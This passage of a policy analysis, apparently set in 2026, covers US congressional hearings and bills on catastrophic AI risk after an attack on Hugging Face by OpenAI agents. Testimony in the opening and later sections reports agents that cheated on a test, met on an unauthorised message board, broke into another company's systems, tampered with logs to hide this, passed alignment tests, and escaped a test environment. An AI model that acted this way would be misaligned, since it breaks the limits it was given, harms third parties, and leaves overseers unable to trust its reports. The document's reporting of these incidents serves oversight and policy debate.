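Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the most detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. He told the Homeland Security subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a message board they were not supposed to have and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had worked out how to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes him as calling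 the attack "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious effort. Witnesses in 2023 had mostly offered policymakers forecasts, but Painter (2026) wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers needed facts about "what we have actually observed".

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots". He said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and that the models were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. When asked how soon models would reason in a form people could not follow, he answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen signs of it in an OpenAI model the year before.

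Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, compared AI with existing tools, which few other witnesses did. He said AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack such systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". His example was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system had pointed an attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

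Both sides can cite this example. An attacker using AI targeted critical infrastructure, one of the harms that opponents of SB 1047 had called theoretical. But an ordinary precaution by the utility stopped the attack, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put defences where attacks happen. Gaudette added that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the money and staff to monitor their networks.

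Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had supported SB 1047, now led the AI Futures Project, a research group. He was most worried about companies handing AI research over to AI, which he thought had about a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he also warned that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had apparently had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether they would behave as intended. That makes reassuring reports from developers less reliable too.

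The witnesses had persuaded the subcommittee that something serious had happened, but senators drew different conclusions. Hawley said "if you break it, you pay for it" and planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told him that existing law on negligence and deceptive practices might apply. Laws against hacking were harder to apply because they usually require proof of intent, and an agent's maker may have had none. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove fault, when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

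Democrats focused on mandatory standards and testing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Blumenthal promoted his bill with Hawley for a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that nobody knew how many incidents companies had not reported.

Senators who were wary of strict rules talked about China and did not deny the danger. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy.

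### How far to trust the evidence

Kahn and Forlini describe the statement that a model hacked a company by itself as both an alarming admission and "a subtle brag". Marketing explains the 2025 ratings reasonably well, because a company can gain a reputation for both power and responsibility by calling its product dangerous and safeguarded. It explains the 2026 disclosures less well. OpenAI had to explain a hacked health portal to a foreign parliament, and Liu reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in a California court over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's experience with Mythos also suggests that warning people is a poor sales strategy. The model's skill at finding security flaws alarmed officials in April, and in June the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos and its public version for about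 two weeks.

Companies still choose what to disclose. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and outsiders reported some incidents before OpenAI did. The public record therefore probably omits some of the worst incidents, although a company might also publish many trivial ones to look open. Kokotajlo suggested a test that does not depend on documents. If OpenAI and Anthropic are sincere about slowing down, their progress towards automating AI research should visibly slow.

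Outside review has helped, but METR had only six days at OpenAI and could investigate only one of several incidents. Kokotajlo compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park after a worker's death and "blocked from asking questions" about the other dinosaur escapes. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wanted a federal body that could demand documents and testimony because, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Unpublished methods are a good reason to doubt a company's conclusions, but legislators who raise this objection can resolve it by requiring companies to open their records.

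The objection that developers do not compare their models with existing tools matters most for weapons and spying, where a trained team or a person with a search engine might do the same thing. It matters much less for agents that act without instructions, because a search engine does not leave a test environment and break into another company's systems.

The hardest question is how much small incidents reveal about large ones. The two experts themselves said that the Hugging Face attack was less severe than a plane crash. It killed nobody, and the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than seize power. Aviation investigators learn from near misses because the same fault can cause a crash under slightly worse conditions. The same reasoning applies to some of what happened at OpenAI, since agents that ignore limits and hide their actions would also be dangerous in a power station. It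 is less useful for predicting deaths, because a catastrophe would also require the agents to have access to something lethal and the people in charge to notice too late. None of the 2026 incidents involved a biological weapon, so they did not help settle how much the next model would help someone make one, which Lofgren and Wiener had argued over in 2024.

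## Congress and the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who sounded measured in the press were frightened in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He gave up his equity when he left.

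Coxon's claim was about what AI developers believe, so his colleagues could confirm or deny it, and several confirmed it. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon.

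In 2024 Helen Toner had told the Senate that many people inside AI companies thought success could lead to extinction. She was describing other people's views, whereas these researchers gave their own, under their own names, while still employed. This is good evidence that they believe what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

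On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He wrote that a swarm of agents like the one that had attacked Hugging Face in July might be able to take over "the entire internet" within 6–12 months, and that without guardrails the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Sam Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks, and asked the government to help with international coordination (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). Amodei's forecast is more useful to a legislator than Coxon's post because it includes a mechanism, a date and a loss. If models still can't do this in September 2027, his timing will have been wrong.

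According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee would handle much of any Senate bill, called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026).

### The dismissals

President Trump answered on 14 September with a post that called the idea of AI seizing control and wiping out humanity "a HOAX", ABC News reported. None of the witnesses, lobbyists or governments in the earlier disputes had gone quite that far, because calling the idea a hoax implies that someone is lying. Chamber of Progress had said in 2024 that SB 1047's scenarios had "no basis in reality".

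Trump said little about what AI models can do. He argued that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that limits on AI would please China. He also said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI risk is a hoax, since he evidently thought there was something to stop. Presidential intervention is also a poor substitute for a reporting law, because a president cannot act on an incident that a company has not told him about, and OpenAI had found many of its own incidents months late.

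Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended a narrower version of Trump's claim. He said that Trump meant only "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", and suggested that the alarm had something to do with an election 49 days away (Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026)). Johnson's reply would answer a prediction that everyone will be dead in ten years, but Hubinger had not made one. Someone who puts the chance at a little over 10% thinks that humanity will probably survive but considers the remaining risk intolerable, and the reply does not address that estimate.

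His second argument did not depend on the fears being overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, adding that they should slow down if they wanted to. He ruled out a moratorium because America would "lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported. Of the main proposals then before Congress, only the one from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar was a moratorium. As for self-policing, a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, which is why Altman and Amodei were asking for help.

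By 23 September Cruz's alarm had faded and he was complaining of rent-seeking, the pursuit of rules that bring a company profits it could not earn in open competition. This is the old claim that people who warn have an interest in being believed, and it conflicts with Trump's account. Trump had asked, as an insult to the executives' business sense, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, asking for them is not rent-seeking, and is a fairly strong sign that the executives mean what they say. Both men could be right only if they were talking about different rules. For example, a long pause might bankrupt a company with huge debts, while a licence that is expensive to obtain might protect it from newcomers.

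A version of the charge also came from the left. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the liberal magazine *The American Prospect*, argued that Coxon's post had produced "mass panic", the worst setting for making policy. Wimbish and Dayen suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, and saw the companies' plan to coordinate their pace as the beginning of a cartel. They suggested just using existing laws.

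It is reasonable to suspect the executives of financial motives, since three rivals that agree to spend less on their next models all save money, whatever the effect on safety. But such motives don't explain Coxon's position, because he had already given up his shares. Concern about a cartel also supports creating a public regulator at least as much as it supports leaving the industry alone, because the regulator would set the pace instead of the companies.

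The appeal to existing law is stronger than Trump's use of it might suggest. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI under the old doctrine of public nuisance, and at the Senate hearing of 30 September a law professor said that negligence law might apply to rogue agents. But these laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and they don't require companies to test their models or disclose the results.

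Some of those who dismissed the warnings had financial interests too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the risks overblown, and he and Trump agreed about this on speakerphone during a podcast recording. Stocks slipped that same Monday because a slower build-out of AI would reduce demand for chips.

The most candid dismissal came from a Democratic ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee, who told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is a defensible rule of thumb for a busy politician, since every prediction of the end of the world whose date has passed has been wrong. But the rule doesn't help distinguish a well-founded extreme prediction from a bad one, which requires looking at the evidence. The same lawmaker thought it "would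 be a waste" for staff to spend time learning a great deal about AI when a new committee could do the work.

### Republicans against the president

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax," and advised anyone telling the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic and others had seen. Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who seldom oppose Trump, also disagreed with him on the record.

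Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk", that AI might become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. In 2024, Scott Wiener and his allies had tried hard to distance SB 1047 from Terminator scenarios, because the word made the bill easy to mock. Kennedy, a conservative, was now using it seriously. Coxon also took the comparison seriously, telling CBS News that AI development "doesn't look that different" from the film (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill*, 2026).

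Politicians who rejected the word "hoax" did not necessarily want a law. Tillis, who was retiring, thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress "could codify some" of the results. Nathaniel Moran of Texas had a bill of his own but wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate, prudent policymaking. Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, and the House left that week for a recess that would last until after the election. Before leaving, it passed a bill on how data centres affect electricity costs. That order of business was consistent with putting present harms first, though nothing suggests that the House chose it for that reason.

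### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks earlier, on 23 July. Trahan later promoted it at the Pro-Human AI Assembly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that a model's escape from its developer's testing environment the week the bill was introduced was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

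The bill takes its main ideas from a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, before the escape. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

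The July bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", a test similar to the one in the EU's AI Act.

The duties grow with the developer. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- **All frontier developers**, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
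- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they did.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI over the same period, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

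The bill goes well beyond SB 53. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for companies' plans, whereas California lets a company write a weak plan and follow it. The maximum fine of $1 million would apply to each day of a violation, so a company that ignored a duty for a month could owe about $30 million. "Loss of control" of a model would count as an incident whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning enough about it, which SB 53 did not require. But the bill's definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means, and the 72-hour period does not start until the company notices the incident.

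The verifiers would have the hardest job. The text of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), calls precautions acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The natural way to read this is as a comparison of expected values:

p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + … > q₁C₁ + q₂C₂ + …

Each B is a possible benefit with probability p, and each C is the cost of a possible catastrophe with probability q. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and the only relevant catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that catastrophe is below 2%. A verifier who can only narrow the chance to between 0.5% and 5% cannot tell whether the model passes.

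The bill is therefore open to the objection that nobody can estimate these probabilities. It makes a licensed outsider, rather than the company, responsible for the estimate, which doesn't answer the objection. Weighing benefits against risks also means that a sufficiently useful model could pass despite a rather high chance of disaster. Many people would not accept a 5% risk of a million deaths however good the model was at medicine.

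The developer chooses and pays the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier can also lose its licence if it approves a model that turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That should make verifiers quick to report weaknesses, perhaps too quick, since listing many minor ones would help protect their licences.

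The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which is looser than "imminent" suggests. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so a court would have to decide whether the power covers such risks.

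The same section would make such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two versions of one model. Under the bill, it would need a written finding and have to defend it. Companies might like this part of the bill more than Trump would, because it replaces a president's discretion with a procedure.

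A little-noticed weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that the under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations may one day be able to do what a model above the threshold can do now. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold in response to such changes, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower the Act's thresholds.

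*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only a single line among the bill's definitions creates the official who must write and enforce nearly all of its rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wanted changes to the bill but called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" (Capitol Releases).

### What would happen to state laws

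The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving laws on their use alone, Roll Call reported. That wording could have displaced rules on training data as well as SB 53. The narrower July bill stops states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the bill targets SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and preserves laws that protect minors. A law that makes developers disclose whose songs they trained on would probably survive, so artists' and children's groups would lose less under the bill than under the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill (Capitol Releases).

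It is less clear how long the displacement would last. Roll Call still described it as three years in September, but Trahan's summary of the July bill gives no time limit. The difference matters because, if federal rules turn out too weak, a state that has to wait three years can at least plan to act in the fourth.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). The groups called the risks "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". The signatories included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, as well as AI safety groups. Children's and consumer groups that had fought the 2025 ban mainly to keep laws on present harms were now also asking for rules on extinction risk.

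### Tests, switches and a duty of care

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on a simpler bill, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced models and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. They wrote to congressional leaders that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI could do to computer systems, and that industry-led testing was not enough, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

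This bill should be the easiest for a sceptic to support. Someone who thinks the evidence is thin has a reason to want better evidence, and the government has no product to sell. The bill would also have addressed Zoe Lofgren's 2024 complaint that the science was too immature for rules. But a test does not stop a dangerous model unless someone has the power to act on the result.

Moran's bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would provide such a power. It would require developers to build a "kill switch" into powerful frontier models and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a model shut down. The switch requirement is the useful part, because an order to shut down a model achieves nothing if the developer can't carry it out. Neither the switch nor the order would work on a copy that someone had stolen or that had moved itself to another computer, so the bill would help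 most if officials act early.

In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. Negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the secretary of commerce could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). The idea resembles the reasonable care required by the final version of SB 1047, but that bill would have let California's attorney general sue careless developers. The Senate proposal, as Reuters described it, centred on a request for proof.

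OpenAI supported these talks more than any other company did, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called regulation "so straightforward" because everyone, "including the industry", wanted it, but this was true only in the most general sense. OpenAI had opposed both of California's bills and now favoured the federal proposal that its critics considered the softest.

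Anthropic's own preferences were less demanding than its criticism implied. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been passing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now. In June the company had said that federal law should replace state rules only if it was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal for mandatory testing. Hashim's criticism is better evidence for Cruz's suspicion than anything in Coxon's post, although a company that wanted only to protect its profits would be unlikely to spend September asking for a slowdown.

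By 29 September the Senate talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election, and Cruz said he was "frustrated" that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar all said they wanted a bill but failed to agree on one in the few days they had, so the talks could stall without anyone convincing senators that the danger was a hoax.

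### A "morally binding" commitment

Johnson said in mid-September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The companies then made a commitment that Trump called "morally binding". Trump conceded more with that phrase than he had on 14 September, because there is no reason to bind anyone against a hoax. The arrangement is limited, however, because a moral obligation carries no fine and gives inspectors no right of entry.

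The leading companies had also made voluntary promises to the Biden administration, and OpenAI's agents still broke into other organisations' systems. A company that breaks a public promise is easier to criticise, and perhaps to sue for deceiving its customers. But when a promise becomes expensive, the companies most likely to keep it are those that least needed it to act responsibly.

### After the election

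In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Several of them had said in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if this happened, and Joe Morelle of New York wanted it to be among the party's top priorities. They will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and to override a veto. An override would take 290 members of the House and 67 senators if everyone votes. The Republicans who told a television channel that the president was wrong are therefore of some importance, but voting to override him would be much harder for them than making those remarks, which caused them a little embarrassment.

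Any bill that Congress does not pass before early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a competitor to Trahan's bill. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside reviewers, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

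None of the three sponsors called the danger speculative or tried to prove that it wasn't. Jacobs said companies were writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The main difference between their bill and the FRONTIER Act is over state law, and the disagreement does not follow party lines. Maloy wanted room for Utah to set its own safeguards, while Trahan, a Democrat, had accepted limits on what Massachusetts could do. A federal floor suits the advocacy groups but denies industry the single set of rules it most wants from a federal law. Beyer said he and his colleagues were still asking experts for advice on the text.

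The new House majority may also create a committee for AI. Ruben Gallego had proposed a bipartisan select committee in September, and Lieu had suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, had not yet decided whether to pursue the idea, according to Solender. Some House members disliked it because a new committee would intrude on existing ones. Responsibility is already scattered, as the FRONTIER Act's referral to two committees at once shows. A new committee could build knowledge that most members lack, but it would take months to staff. Select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, and if this one could not, the existing committees would still have to agree on a bill.

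## The cases compared and the arguments tested

Critics of rules for frontier AI have called catastrophic risk speculative in four senses: the harm has never happened, there is no evidence or mechanism for it, nobody can estimate its probability, or the people who warn of it have something to gain. Hardly anyone used all four senses, and some of the most influential opponents used none of them.

| Case | Who dismissed the risk | In what sense | Evidence cited | Main reply | What became of the rule |
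|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Gebru, Bender and colleagues | Never happened; interested source | Harms already affecting workers, artists and others | One law can address both kinds of harm | No government imposed a pause |
| Senate hearings, 2023–24 | No senator; two journalists discussing the first hearing | Interested source | Altman's resistance to some rules | Academics and former staff gave similar warnings | The licensing framework did not become law |
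| EU AI Act, 2023 | Executives' open letter; Arthur Mensch of Mistral | Cannot be estimated; no evidence | Behaviour of the models then on sale | Even opponents agreed that developers should disclose and test | Adopted, with extra duties for the most capable models |
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | CDT Europe; Hugging Face | No evidence; cannot be estimated; interested source | A review of research on open models; a study finding no immediate biological risk | Incomplete science calls for precaution | Four risks compulsory, including weapons and loss of control |
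| SB 1047, 2024 | Chamber of Progress; Zoe Lofgren; a coalition seeking a veto | Never happened; no evidence; cannot be estimated | The same review; a study of how models gain skills | The bill covered only models that did not exist yet | Passed, then vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | No opponent that the committee's staff quoted | None | None | Newsom's experts: good evidence need not include an accident | Signed |
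| Company reports, 2025–26 | Yann LeCun; David Sacks | Interested source | Little beyond the motive itself | Victims could confirm the attacks | Australia planned a regulator; no new federal law in the US |
| Congress, autumn 2026 | Donald Trump; Mike Johnson; Ted Cruz | No evidence; interested source | Little about what models can do | Current staff backed the warnings; AI agents had attacked outsiders | A voluntary accord; three bills pending |

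### Where the objection appeared and where it mattered

The two bluntest dismissals were Chamber of Progress's "no basis in reality" in 2024 and Trump's "hoax" in 2026, and neither came with evidence about AI models. Opponents with more influence over a rule's text usually didn't dispute the danger. France, Germany and Italy focused on the design of the law, and OpenAI focused on the patchwork of state rules. By 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce was citing "very real risks".

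The research opponents cited was mostly sound, but it covered open models or models that already existed, while the rules were aimed largely at later ones. Supporters had a different weakness, since they relied mainly on testimony until 2025.

The same doubt also has more effect in some institutions than in others. In Brussels the three governments had to bargain, and they got codes of practice but did not remove the binding duties. In California the legislature passed both of Wiener's bills, so the decision fell to Newsom, who never called the danger speculative. In the US Senate, a sceptic can delay a rule without persuading anyone that the risk is unreal, because a single member can stop a bill that its sponsor is trying to pass quickly without a recorded vote. Around the end of September 2026, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according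 to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and the tax agency's customer service, went through.

Even so, outright dismissal lost support in Washington that autumn. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and allows for later laws. By early December a White House body called the SI Force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

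*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal bills as of 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, senators were negotiating a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act accordingly, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first version with her, has not formally signed on to the new one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, which is close to the licensing that Altman suggested in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, though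 most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

### Four quiet years

In the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, no AI model caused a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 describes. Suppose that every year carries the same chance p of such a catastrophe, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest yearly chance that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

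p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Four years without a catastrophe put the 95% upper confidence limit on its annual probability at about 53%. The record therefore rules out only the view that a catastrophe is more likely than not each year, which none of the witnesses or bill authors held. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the limit to 26%, and it would take 299 years to lower it below 1%.

The record does not support high estimates either, and is weak evidence against them. Four years without a catastrophe would have a 96% probability if the yearly chance were 1%, and a 41% probability if it were 20%. Someone who began undecided between those two figures should now favour the lower one by a little over two to one. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 put the risk at 21.5% over five years, which is about 4.7% a year if spread evenly. The record so far does not contradict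 that estimate, since it made a first year without a catastrophe 95% likely.

The assumption that all years are equally risky is wrong. A 2023 chatbot could not have sent hundreds of agents into another company's systems, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about models that can. If only 2026 resembles the years ahead, n is 1 and the limit rises to 95%. Defences may improve as well, but a sceptic who relies on that is arguing from the defences and no longer from the record.

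An AI catastrophe has never happened, but that is a poor basis for predicting whether one will, because AI is still changing. The argument would be much stronger if the technology had stayed the same for decades.

### No evidence, or no mechanism

Events have weakened this claim more than the others, though not equally for every risk. For cyberattacks and loss of control, the spying campaign of 2025 and the Hugging Face attack of 2026 showed that the mechanism is real, though a sceptic can still ask how such an attack would grow into a catastrophe.

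For biological weapons, much of the evidence still comes from tests and from developers' precautionary ratings. Lofgren was right in 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence", and it is fair to call the public evidence on biology thin even now. But a legislator should limit that claim to biology. It was already too strong as a claim about AI risk in general when Chamber of Progress made it, two years after the drug-design experiment on chemical weapons.

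### What a rule must prevent to pay for itself

Suppose, as many sceptics say, that nobody can put a reliable number on the risk. A legislature still has to decide, and for that it needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the point at which a rule pays for itself. If a rule costs C a year and cuts the yearly chance p of a loss L by a fraction r, its expected saving is r × p × L. It breaks even when

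p = C / (r × L)

The following figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real bill. They show the yearly chance of catastrophe at which the rule would break even if it cut that risk by a tenth.

| Cost of the rule per year | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

A rule that costs $100 million a year and prevents a tenth of expected losses would be well worth its cost against a trillion-dollar disaster, even if the annual chance of that disaster were only 1%. Against a billion-dollar disaster, it would break even only if the disaster were certain to happen every year. At $500 million, where SB 1047's definition of critical harm began, the rule would prevent at most $50 million in damage a year, which is less than it costs. Supporters of a costly rule therefore have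 to argue from larger disasters (or from deaths, which these calculations leave out), while a cheap rule like SB 53 can be worthwhile for much smaller ones.

Uncertainty about the probability matters only when the plausible range includes the break-even point. If the yearly chance is known only to lie between 0.5% and 5%, the $100 million rule is clearly worth its cost against a loss of $1 trillion, but may or may not be against a loss of $100 billion. The fraction r by which the rule cuts the risk is probably harder to know than p, and legislators argued about it much less. If r is a thousandth instead of a tenth, the break-even chance for the trillion-dollar loss rises from 0.1% to 10%. The objection that companies will fill in the forms and change nothing is stronger than the objection that the odds are unknown.

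The serious objection to such calculations is that they can justify almost any rule if the assumed loss is large enough. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A rule that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth could then cost a trillion dollars a year and still break even if the yearly chance were one in 8,000. Few people could say with confidence whether the real chance is above or below that. Opponents can justify rejecting the rule in the same way, by assuming that it would delay a cure for cancer.

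*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues that the bigger the potential disaster, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. That seems right about attention, but a trillion-dollar rule needs a much stronger case than a hearing or a test. An estimate of expected loss is more trustworthy when it describes how the loss would happen and when changing each number tenfold doesn't change the conclusion. "Nobody can estimate it" is therefore a good argument against precise claims and expensive rules, but a weak one against cheap rules that would improve the estimate.

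### Who gains from the warnings

Suspicion of motives grew as the warnings became louder. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans in Congress who called the warnings a money grab and seemed to trust the technology while distrusting the largest companies that make it. Those views are in tension, because a person who distrusts the makers has little reason to rely on their products without outside tests.

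A financial motive explains some warnings much better than others. It is a poor explanation for warnings from academics such as Bengio and Russell. They may gain attention or research grants, but so may academics who call the fears exaggerated. It is an even worse explanation for Jacob Coxon's warnings, since he gave up his Anthropic equity less than three weeks before reports of a prospectus that, Basu writes, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

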